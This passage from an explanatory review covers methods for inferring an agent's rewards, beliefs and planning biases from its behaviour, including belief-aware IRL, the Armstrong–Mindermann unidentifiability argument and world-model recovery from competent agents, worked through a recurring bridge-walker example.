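The second term now rewards world models that would have predicted what happened. The weight $\lambda$ is the observer's prior confidence that the agent understands its environment. When $\lambda$ is zero, only the agent's actions constrain the inferred beliefs. Making $\lambda$ very large is close to assuming that the agent has rational expectations wherever there are data.

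They compared several values of $\lambda$ in a simulated five-by-five grid where the expert walks to the top-right corner. The inferred reward function assigned each square a probability, and should have put all of it on that corner. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the corner and the two squares next to it received only 39% of the total. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they received 91%, although the corner itself had only 43%. The low value of $\lambda$ also produced beliefs that were too optimistic, with the agent expecting to make impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. If it seems that an agent can expect any action to take it somewhere good, the observer has little reason to put the reward in the right place.

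The expert in this test understood the grid perfectly, so a strong prior on accurate beliefs was bound to help. Such a prior can do harm when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Every pair on the line $c = 10p - 6$ explains the walker's choices equally well, so if the observer has no prior opinion about $c$, even a tiny $\lambda$ determines which pair they infer. They set $p$ to the share of her crossings on which the bridge was open. If that share is 100%, they infer $c = 4$, just as if they had assumed that she knows the bridge is always open.

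The inferred beliefs are different for places the agent never went. Wei and colleagues show that when $\lambda$ is large, fitting the beliefs amounts to planning for the worst case outside the data, because pessimistic beliefs help explain why the expert stayed away. This is useful for training a robot, which learns to avoid situations it knows little about. Their two algorithms beat the other methods on six of nine combinations of a simulated walking or running robot and a dataset. But the expert may have had no reason to visit those places, in which case she didn't hold the pessimistic beliefs that the method infers. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

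### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy and colleagues first watch the agent in tasks where they know the reward. Suppose the walker also sends parcels by courier. A parcel that arrives is worth 10 to her, and the courier charges 4 by road and 1 by bridge. The courier does the crossing, so her dislike of crossing the bridge doesn't matter, and the log odds that she chooses the road are $7 - 10p$.

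If she sends 73% of her parcels by road, $p$ must be 0.6. The formula for her own trips, $c = 10p - 6$, then gives $c = 0$, so the observer can conclude that she doesn't mind the bridge. If she sends only 5% of her parcels by road, $p$ is 1 and $c$ is 4. The observer has to assume that her beliefs about the bridge are the same for parcels as for her own trips, and that her choices are equally noisy in both.

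For larger problems, the method works like this:

1. Record a person's actions in several tasks with known rewards.
2. Fit a separate set of Q-values for each task, so that softmax choice makes the recorded actions likely.
3. At the same time, fit a single world model that connects the Q-values of every task to its reward through the softened Bellman equation.
4. Use this world model in place of the true dynamics when inferring what the person wants in a new task.

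The second and third steps minimise

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

Here $i$ numbers the tasks, $\delta_i(s,a)$ is the gap between the two sides of the softened Bellman equation, and $\rho$ sets how heavily the method penalises that gap. When there are too many states to check, the method checks a random sample of them.

A single training task is usually not enough to identify a person's beliefs. If a person is steering towards one target, a world model in which every action leads straight to that target would explain anything they do. That model fails once they steer towards other targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the world model to outcomes that some action could produce. Under this limit, the model can represent a person who is wrong about which button moves them left, but not one who expects a button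 to carry them across the map. In principle the method could work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that the beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

In the first simulation, a user moves around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls, much like the rat whose levers the experimenter swapped. The method recovered the user's beliefs more accurately with more training tasks, and when the controls were scrambled the same way on every square rather than differently from square to square. In the second, a user believes that the object they are steering stops immediately after each push, but it keeps moving. The method correctly inferred that the user ignores inertia.

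The researchers then used the scrambled grid to test whether knowing the user's beliefs helps to infer rewards. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed under the assumption that the user understood the controls, but inferred rewards accurately with the learned world model. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together without any tasks whose rewards were known, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

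In the human study, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. The researchers represented the players' beliefs as values for the game's seven physical settings, such as engine power and game speed. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did and, as a result, had weaker forces.

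As a test, a computer used the slower game to work out where each player was trying to go next, then fired whichever thruster would take the craft there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The help clearly worked, but this is weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs about the game. A player who understands the physics but reacts too slowly might also play as if the game were slower, and would also benefit from a craft that responds more gently. With assistance, the craft's average speed fell by 30% and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Reddy and colleagues note that people may also know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. Which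 explanation is right may not matter for predicting what a player will do, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to explain the physics or slow the game down.

The researchers also tested whether they could infer unknown rewards only in simulation, not in the human study. Their method requires the real dynamics to be known and the person's beliefs to stay the same. In the continuous tasks, they described beliefs with at most seven numbers, and they expect that using more would require better ways to rule out implausible world models.

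### The beliefs of tennis servers

The reward in professional tennis is known, and Rawat and Rust set it at 1 if the server wins the game and 0 if he loses. At 40–30, for example, he wins the game if he wins the point, and otherwise the score goes to deuce. If he expects to win 60% of points, he should win about 69% of games from deuce, so winning this point rather than losing it raises his chance of winning the game by about 31 percentage points. If he also thinks that serving to the receiver's left rather than at the body raises his chance of winning the point by five percentage points, then serving left raises his chance of winning the game by about 1.5 percentage points. This calculation doesn't depend on his tastes. Rawat and Rust also had to restrict the form of the players' beliefs.

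In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) used recorded serves to test whether the players were making mistakes. If server and receiver both play optimally against each other, every serving strategy should give the server the same chance of winning the game. The data contradicted this. The researchers then calculated the best strategy against each receiver's existing behaviour and found that most elite servers would win significantly more often with it. A receiver who noticed the change would probably adapt, so the gain might not last.

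Researchers disagree about how far professionals' serves are from optimal. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, studied nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were very close to what the theory of optimal play predicts, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players came closer to the theory. If the best players serve almost optimally, they make few mistakes that false beliefs could explain. But the two studies used different tests, and a strategy for a whole game can contain mistakes that are hard to see in the win rates of individual serves.

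The reward may also be less certain than it seems. A server might save his strength for the next set, or avoid showing his best serve before an important point. An observer who assumes he cares only about the current game would wrongly attribute these choices to a false belief about where to serve. This reverses the error in the bridge example, where the observer mistook a belief for a preference.

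### Inverse rational control

*Inverse rational control*, a method used in neuroscience, assumes that an animal acts optimally for the task it thinks it is in. The observer defines a family of possible tasks that differ in a few parameters, such as how often food appears and how much effort it takes to fetch, and looks for the values that make the animal's behaviour most likely.

Suppose an animal has just emptied a feeding box and believes that new food arrives with probability $q$ at each step. After $t$ steps without checking, it should think the box contains food with probability $1 - (1-q)^t$. For simplicity, let food be worth 1, measure the effort of the trip on the same scale, and assume the animal goes back as soon as the probability of food reaches that effort. A wait of seven steps then fits an animal that believes $q = 0.1$ and puts the effort at 0.5, but it also fits one that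 believes $q = 0.05$ and puts the effort at 0.3. Doubling the amount of food would bring the first animal back after three steps and the second after four, so an observer would need a lot of precise data to tell them apart.

In "Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes" (2020), Zhengwei Wu and colleagues used the inferred task to reconstruct what an agent should believe at each moment, then looked for those beliefs in its neural activity. If the reconstruction is right, the activity should track the beliefs even when the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal them, which provides a check that behaviour alone can't. The researchers demonstrated this on an artificial neural network trained to forage, and found activity corresponding to the inferred beliefs. A living brain is a harder test because researchers can record only some of its neurons and don't know which family of tasks the animal has in mind.

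Minhae Kwon and colleagues extended the method in the same year to tasks with continuous movement. They trained an artificial agent on many versions of a task, so that they could look up the best behaviour for each set of beliefs without solving the task again. Wei and colleagues point out that this works only if the researchers know in advance which versions to train on. The method will attribute the wrong beliefs to an animal whose misconception falls outside that range, however much data there is.

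### Watching an agent learn

Most of these methods assume that the agent's beliefs about how the world works stay the same while the observer collects data. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) studied agents that are still learning and found that this learning can help the observer.

They give the example of an agent with two buttons. The first delivers an apple and the second a banana, except that the fruits are sometimes switched. If the switch happens half the time, both buttons are equally likely to deliver either fruit. An experienced agent then has no reason to prefer either button, so we can't infer from its choices which fruit it likes. A beginner doesn't know this. If it presses the first button, gets a banana and presses the same button again, it probably likes bananas. If it changes buttons, it probably prefers apples.

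To use this information, the observer replays the agent's experience for each possible reward function. After every trajectory, the observer works out what the agent would have learned under that reward function and how likely that would make the agent's next actions.

An observer watching an agent learn can even distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which is impossible from any amount of settled behaviour in a single environment. Suppose a learner expects 0 from each of two actions, tries one and finds it is worth 1. It will tend to repeat that action. If shaping lowers the value of both actions by 5, the first is worth −4, and the learner will tend to switch to the one it hasn't tried. In a simulation with four shaped rewards, Giles and Chan's observer became almost certain of the right one after watching a learner, but learned nothing from watching a settled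 agent.

However, this depends on knowing what the learner expected at the start. A learner with the original reward that initially expected 5 from each action would also switch. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for Q-learning, shaping the reward has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Giles and Chan set these estimates to zero and told the observer, but nobody knows what a human learner expects before the first attempt.

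In a more ordinary grid with 25 possible rewards, learners revealed more about their rewards than settled agents did when choices were noisy ($\sigma = 0.5$), and less when choices were precise ($\sigma = 0.1$). When the observer mistook one kind of agent for the other, the probability of the true reward was barely above its initial 4% even after 181 trajectories. Getting the details of the learning process somewhat wrong did much less harm. These results support the common approach of letting people practise before recording them, at least when the observer intends to treat them as experts.

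All these results come from simulations with a short list of possible rewards. Human learners also read instructions, watch others and suddenly realise how something works. An observer who assumes gradual trial and error could mistake a sudden gain in understanding for a change in what the person wants.

### What each method holds fixed

| Method | What it infers | What it holds fixed | What researchers tried it on |
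|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | Goal | Correct beliefs about the maze | People's judgements of animations |
| Food-truck model | Preferences and initial belief | Map, what the agent can see, priors | People's judgements of animations |
| Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman | Preferences, beliefs and type of discounting | List of possible errors | Small scenarios and people's judgements |
| Herman and colleagues | Reward and dynamics | Beliefs equal to the true dynamics (in the experiments) | Simulated navigation |
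| Wei and colleagues | Reward and beliefs | How far to trust that beliefs are accurate | Simulated experts |
| Reddy and colleagues | Beliefs, then reward or next move | Rewards of the training tasks, unchanging beliefs | Simulated users, 12 people playing a game |
| Tennis study | Beliefs about serves | Reward for winning the game, form of the beliefs | Professional matches |
| Inverse rational control | Costs and beliefs | Family of possible tasks, optimal behaviour within it | Artificial neural network |
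| Giles and Chan | Reward | Learning rule and starting estimates | Simulated learners |

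## When the agent's rationality is unknown

Every method in the last section assumed something about how the agent turns preferences and beliefs into actions, even if only a list of possible errors. Without any such assumption, the observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how well it plans from the same behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone can't settle this, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. They call whatever connects a reward function to behaviour a *planner*. The walker's planner includes her arithmetic, her impatience and her beliefs about the bridge. If $F$ is the planner and $R$ the reward function, her policy is $\pi = F(R)$. The argument then goes as follows:

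1. The observer knows at most the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, and wants to split it into a planner and a reward function.
2. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into that policy.
3. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function, and the observer needs some other reason to prefer one pair.
4. Simplicity is the usual candidate. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, and reversing the sign of both halves of a sensible pair leaves it about as simple as before.
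5. The pair that people would call sensible is more complicated than the absurd ones, so simplicity doesn't lead to it.

The proof of the second step takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless.

Suppose the walker always takes the road. She knows that the bridge is always open, but her dislike of crossing it lowers its value to her by 4. The road is worth 6 to her and the bridge 5. The table lists this explanation of her choice and four others.

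| Explanation | How she chooses | What she wants | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Takes the best option | To reach the goal, preferably not by the bridge | A better road |
| Habit | Takes the road whatever she wants | Nothing | Nothing |
| Love of roads | Takes the step she likes most | To take the road | More road |
| Hatred of roads | Takes the step she likes least | Not to take the road | Closing the road |
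| Sensible, reversed | Takes the worst option | To stay away from the goal | Blocking both routes |

In the reversed explanation, the road is worth −6 and the bridge −5, and she picks the road because it is worse.

Watching her in more environments doesn't help. It could separate the rewards in earlier sections because the observer knew how she made decisions. Here the observer doesn't know, and a planner can respond to each new environment in any way. If she reacts to a new sign at the fork, the habit explanation can include that reaction. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

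They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. The shortest program for any pair that fits can be extended with a few instructions that run its planner on its reward function to get the policy, then output a planner that follows this policy whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero. This is the habit explanation, so it is only slightly longer than the shortest explanation. The love and the hatred of roads can be produced in the same way, and the reversed explanation needs only two minus signs. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

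### Whether simplicity could still work

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the shortest, but the sensible pair might be the shortest. Perhaps the shortest program that produces everything a person would do is one that specifies what she wants and how she thinks. The habit explanation would then have to contain that program plus a few instructions, so it would be longer, and an observer who always chose the shortest pair would choose correctly.

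Armstrong and Mindermann offer informal reasons to doubt this. A sensible pair has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, for example why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Nobody has found a simple way to do this in thousands of years of thinking about human rationality. But this failure only shows that the sensible pair is complicated, and human behaviour is complicated too.

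Their better reason is that the sensible pair contains judgements that the behaviour doesn't. A complete record of a shopper's choices would show that an irrelevant number made her pay more, and that she pays more for better-tasting chocolate. It wouldn't show that the first is a mistake and the second a preference. If a program can reproduce her choices without that distinction, adding it makes the program longer.

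Physicists trust simplicity even though a similar worry applies to physics, where a description of the universe could put its entire history into the starting conditions and leave the laws empty. But a physicist who can predict the result of every possible experiment has most of what she wants. An observer who can predict everything the walker would do still has to decide what the walker is trying to achieve.

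The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. Its two minus signs don't make it inherently longer, because which version needs them depends on convention. Control engineers, for example, describe an agent as minimising a cost, and the mathematics is identical for an agent that wants the same quantity and is perfectly bad at getting it. The difference matters in practice when someone builds a machine to maximise whatever the observer has labelled "reward".

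### What people assume about one another

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Nobody who sees the walker on the road suspects her of trying to avoid her destination. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that people usually have some success in getting what they want, which rules out the reversed explanation. But behaviour alone doesn't supply this assumption, so an observer who lacked it couldn't learn it by watching for longer. Asking the walker doesn't solve the problem, because her answer, "I wanted to get there", is one more action that a perverse enough planner would also produce from the opposite goal.

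Observers can infer an agent's goals even when its rationality is unknown, if they start with the right assumptions, but it is less clear how far people's own assumptions can be trusted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some people in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument.

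Evidence from inside the agent may help. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew what each part of the procedure represented, and examining a human brain does not by itself reveal this.

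Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

Christiano's reason is that accuracy is the wrong standard. A perfectly accurate model of the walker would take the same routes as she does, mistakes included. To do better, a machine has to identify her mistakes, and what counts as a mistake depends entirely on the observer's model of error. Predicting her behaviour more accurately doesn't help to identify them. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He thinks simple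 error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Learning how an agent plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. Because this is impossible without assumptions, they assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' work, or that the agent is close to optimal.

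One approach represents the agent's planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network imitates the agent's planning, the observer can hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the policy matches what the agent did.

They tested this on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. There were six basic kinds of agent: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident about their moves, underconfident about their moves, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Another six were noisy versions of these. The researchers then computed how much of the possible reward a machine would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function.

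| How the observer modelled the agent | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learned its planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from an optimal planner and adjusted it | 86.4% |

Learning the planner helped, but the network was only an approximate planner in all four cases. For an optimal agent, replacing it with an exact planner raised the share from 87% to 98%, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But an optimal agent is a favourable case for the exact planner, which averaged only 72% over all twelve kinds of agent because it scored about 9% on two of the noisy ones. An exact planner is useful if the observer already knows roughly how the agent decides.

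One version adjusted the planner and the reward together without starting from an optimal planner. It predicted the agents' moves in grids with new walls better than any other version, for every kind of agent. For the optimal agent it got 72% of moves right, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Yet its inferred rewards earned less than 3% of what was possible. The figure was the same for all twelve kinds of agent, so the network had probably learned to account for all the behaviour through the planner and left the reward almost unchanged. This is an example of the habit explanation, and anyone choosing a model by its predictions would have picked this version.

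### Which mistakes about the decision rule matter

An observer who can't learn the agent's decision rule has to assume one, and some wrong assumptions do little harm. Skalse and Abate identified exactly which assumptions these are for an observer who has unlimited data and is right about the dynamics and the discount factor.

If the observer assumes softmax choice, the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one as long as the agent takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best actions most often. How the agent divides its remaining choices doesn't matter. If the observer assumes that the agent is always optimal, any departure from optimal behaviour can lead to an inferred reward with different best policies.

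Ranking all policies correctly is more demanding, because an observer who assumes softmax choice or maximum causal entropy can be wrong only about the amount of noise. Suppose a ferry also runs to the walker's goal, and the road is worth 6 to her, the bridge 5 and the ferry 0. She takes the road on 80% of her trips. On the rest she isn't paying attention and is equally likely to take the bridge or the ferry. An observer who assumes softmax choice will correctly conclude that she likes the road best, but will wrongly conclude that she likes the bridge and the ferry equally, which makes no difference unless the road closes.

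Systematic biases are a bigger problem than inattention, because a biased agent may take the wrong action most of the time. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from rationality, including noise, by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. An optimistic agent, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes. Observers who wrongly assumed softmax choice sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. In one case, a short-sighted agent went for a small reward nearby because a larger one lay beyond its planning horizon, and the observer concluded that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one.

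But a bias could help if the observer knew about it. Seven of the eight departures from rationality revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver with one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars with all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing and gave the true one a typical probability of 25%, the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot, which raised the typical probability to 50%.

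These comparisons use each bias at its most informative strength, with an observer who knows that strength exactly. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming softmax choice. Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check an inferred one against it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a nearly correct model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to an almost arbitrarily wrong inferred reward. This can happen when actions are continuous, as with the speed of a hand, if the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and differs only at the precise speeds in the recording. But it would take an adversary who had seen the recording to construct such a case.

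Under a further condition, the error in the reward has a limit. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward weights, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the agent's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that the observer's model predicts for the true weights. Then, on average over recordings,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

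The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much worse the observer's model predicts the agent's actions than the agent's own policy would. Halving it halves the upper bound on the squared error, so improving models of people should be worthwhile.

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least $\kappa$ as the reward weights change. An action may become more likely and then less likely as a reward grows, but not the other way round. Hong and colleagues consider this natural and give a navigation problem where it fails. It also fails for the sophisticated diner from the last section if the nearer doughnut shop is closed. When doughnuts tempt her a little, she takes the short route to the café. When they tempt her more, she takes the long route to avoid them, and when they tempt her more still, she takes the short route again to get one.

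The limit can also be loose. For a softmax choice between two options, the curvature is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of one of them. The factor $2/\kappa$ is 8 at $P = 0.5$, but it is at least 200 if some admissible weights make the agent choose one option 99% of the time. In grids and in Lunar Lander, with both simulated biases and recordings of real players, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. Their theorem assumes that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely, so it doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result that tiny errors in the assumed dynamics can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

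### Whether there is an objective to find

Christiano suspects that if cognitive scientists ever understand the brain well, they may conclude that "what does this person want?" was never a well-defined question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had long argued that it has an answer. Someone who takes what he called the *intentional stance* towards a thing works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act rationally on both. In his view, having beliefs and desires just means being something whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail.

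The alternatives to the intentional stance are to predict from physics or from how something is designed to work. Dennett's example of a bad candidate for the intentional stance is a lectern. Supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there correctly predicts that it will stay put, but everyone could predict that already. A chess computer is a good candidate, because hardly anyone could predict its moves from its circuits, while assuming that it will make the best move works fairly well. So an observer who finds a reward function that fits a system's behaviour has not yet shown that the system has a goal. The intentional stance also starts by assuming rationality, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

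In "Agents and Devices" (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by the output it gives for each input, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to find the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device.

For example, suppose a vehicle passes ten different forks and turns towards the same barn each time. A device model with a separate, unknown turn for every fork gives this sequence a probability of $1/2^{10}$, or about one in 1,000. An agent model with 100 equally likely destinations, and a 95% chance of the right turn at each fork, gives it $0.01 \times 0.95^{10}$, or about six in 1,000. If both kinds of system were equally likely beforehand, the vehicle is now about six times as likely to be an agent as a device. After twenty forks, it is about 3,800 times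 as likely. But if the vehicle had turned left every time, a device model that included the simple rule "turn left" could easily have been the more probable explanation. The result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers, which is why the paper's subtitle calls its definition of agency relative.

In "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues replaced this either-or question with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a goal $U$ than by guessing at random. For an MDP with $m$ actions in every state, it is

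$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_t \Big( \log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{m} \Big) \Big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum causal entropy policy for $U$ and $\beta$, the inverse of $\sigma$, sets how consistently it pursues the goal. A walker who takes the road on 73% of her trips scores 0.11 for the goal of taking the road. If she always took it, she would score $\log 2$, or 0.69, the most that one choice between two options allows. In a small simulated grid, the score fell as the researchers made an agent act at random more often.

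The score doesn't remove the ambiguity about goals. $\beta$ can be negative, so the walker scores just as high if we assume the goal is to take the bridge and the walker reliably fails at it. If the goal is unknown, the observer can look for the one with the highest score, but has to restrict the candidates first. Otherwise a machine that always turns left would get the maximum score for the goal of turning left. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer consider only goals about particular outcomes, such as where the machine ends up. A system scores zero for goals about outcomes it can't influence, such as the wind in Rolland and colleagues' grid.

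## Recovering an agent's world model and predicting it in new situations

Observers usually have to infer what an agent wants, but someone who gives a machine instructions already knows what it is supposed to achieve. They can instead use its behaviour to infer its world model. Reddy and colleagues did this with Lunar Lander, where they knew which spot each player was aiming for. Richens and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an observer can recover a world model from its choices alone.

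### Ten days at the bridge

Suppose the walker agrees to go to the bridge on each of the next ten days. Before she starts, she must predict whether it will be open on at most $r$ of those days or on more than $r$, and she wins a prize if she is right. If she believes that the bridge is open with probability 0.6 each day, she gives "at most 5" a 37% chance and "at most 6" a 62% chance. She will therefore predict "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to 5, and "at most $r$" for every $r$ from 6 upwards.

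An observer who offers her the choice for every $r$ and sees her switch at 6 can conclude that her $p$ is between about 0.55 and 0.65. With a hundred days instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. Her dislike of the bridge doesn't affect the answer, because she makes the same trips whichever prediction she chooses. The method assumes that the prize is worth the same to her in either case, which is the assumption that Aumann questioned.

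The proof by Richens and colleagues uses the same idea. The observer tells the agent to go to a state $s$, take an action $a$, see whether it ends up in $s'$, then return to $s$ and repeat. The agent can succeed in two ways, by reaching $s'$ at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and its choice of action shows which it is aiming for. From the value of $r$ at which the agent switches, the observer can work out the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole transition function.

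The result depends on three sets of assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, it always sees which state it is in, and the transition probabilities never change.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state immediately, in the next step or eventually. It can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
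- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is its *failure rate*.

The agent doesn't have to be rational in the economist's sense or have a particular design. The third assumption is also stronger than necessary for the proof, because the observer uses only a small set of the possible goals.

### How accurate the recovered model is

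Writing $T$ for the true probability of a transition and $\hat T$ for the recovered one, the error is at most

$$|\hat T - T| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the estimate recovered from an optimal agent has an error of at most $\sqrt{0.5/100}$, or about 0.07. For an agent with a failure rate of 50%, the limit rises only to 0.10.

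The limit rises so little because a fairly competent agent can choose wrongly only when the alternatives are close in probability. If the walker's failure rate is 50%, she may predict "at most 5" even though it has a 37% chance and the alternative has 63%. She can't predict "at most 4", which has a 17% chance against 83%. Her switch can therefore come only at 5, 6 or 7.

Longer goals can compensate for almost any failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 99% still gives an error of at most 0.07 if that rate holds for goals of depth 10,001. For rare events, however, the error can be large relative to the probability being estimated. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent with no failures at depth 101 gives an error of up to 0.0045, more than four times that probability. An agent can therefore do well on these goals without knowing much about unlikely accidents, which may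 be what an observer most wants to learn about.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, some much longer than others. At every goal depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. But they were accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for larger systems, whose abilities are also usually uneven, but the environment was small and the agents could see all of it.

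### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The method fails completely for an agent that pursues only outcomes in the next step. Suppose the walker wants to be across the river one step from now and can take the bridge or a ferry. If she takes the bridge, she must think it at least as likely as the ferry to get her across, but she could give the bridge 90% and the ferry 80%, or the bridge 2% and the ferry 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices of this kind put no limit on any transition probability.

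The ten-day prediction works because the observer can compare the bridge's chances with a count, $r$, instead of with another action whose chances are just as unknown. Such a count is possible only if the agent pursues a goal over several steps.

### What it means for a policy to contain a world model

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. An agent that understands its environment but plans badly could also know more than the procedure recovers.

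The *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is an older result with a similar reputation, but it shows less. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, anything that controls a system well always responds to the same state in the same way. It is reputed to prove that such a controller must be a model of the system, but a controller that does the same thing in every state would also respond consistently, and it would be odd to call that a model.

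The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent in the real world, so the model it recovers is close to the true dynamics. That model wouldn't show the beliefs of a walker who wrongly doubts that the bridge is open. For her, the observer can replace the third assumption with the assumption that she acts nearly as well as possible *according to her own world model*. The same procedure then recovers what she believes, whether or not it is true.

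### Extracting a world model from Q-values

An observer with access to a machine's internals may be able to read its Q-values directly instead of inferring beliefs from its choices. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use these to recover the world model. For a goal $g$ whose reward $r_g$ depends on the state the agent reaches, the Bellman equation is

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s') \,\big].$$

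*P-learning* recovers an agent's world model by keeping $Q$ fixed and adjusting the transition function $T$ until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree, whereas Q-learning keeps the environment fixed and adjusts $Q$. Each goal gives one equation for each state and action, so more goals narrow down the possible world models.

Suppose an action can lead to three rooms, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to an agent with a certain goal, and the agent gives the action a Q-value of 0.5. The agent may expect to end up in the second room, or it may expect the first and third rooms with equal probability. If the observer knows that the action always has the same result, the agent must expect the second room. Otherwise the observer needs the agent's Q-value for another goal. If the second room is worth 1 for that goal and the others are worth 0, the Q-value will be 1 if the agent expects the second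 room and 0 if it expects the first or third.

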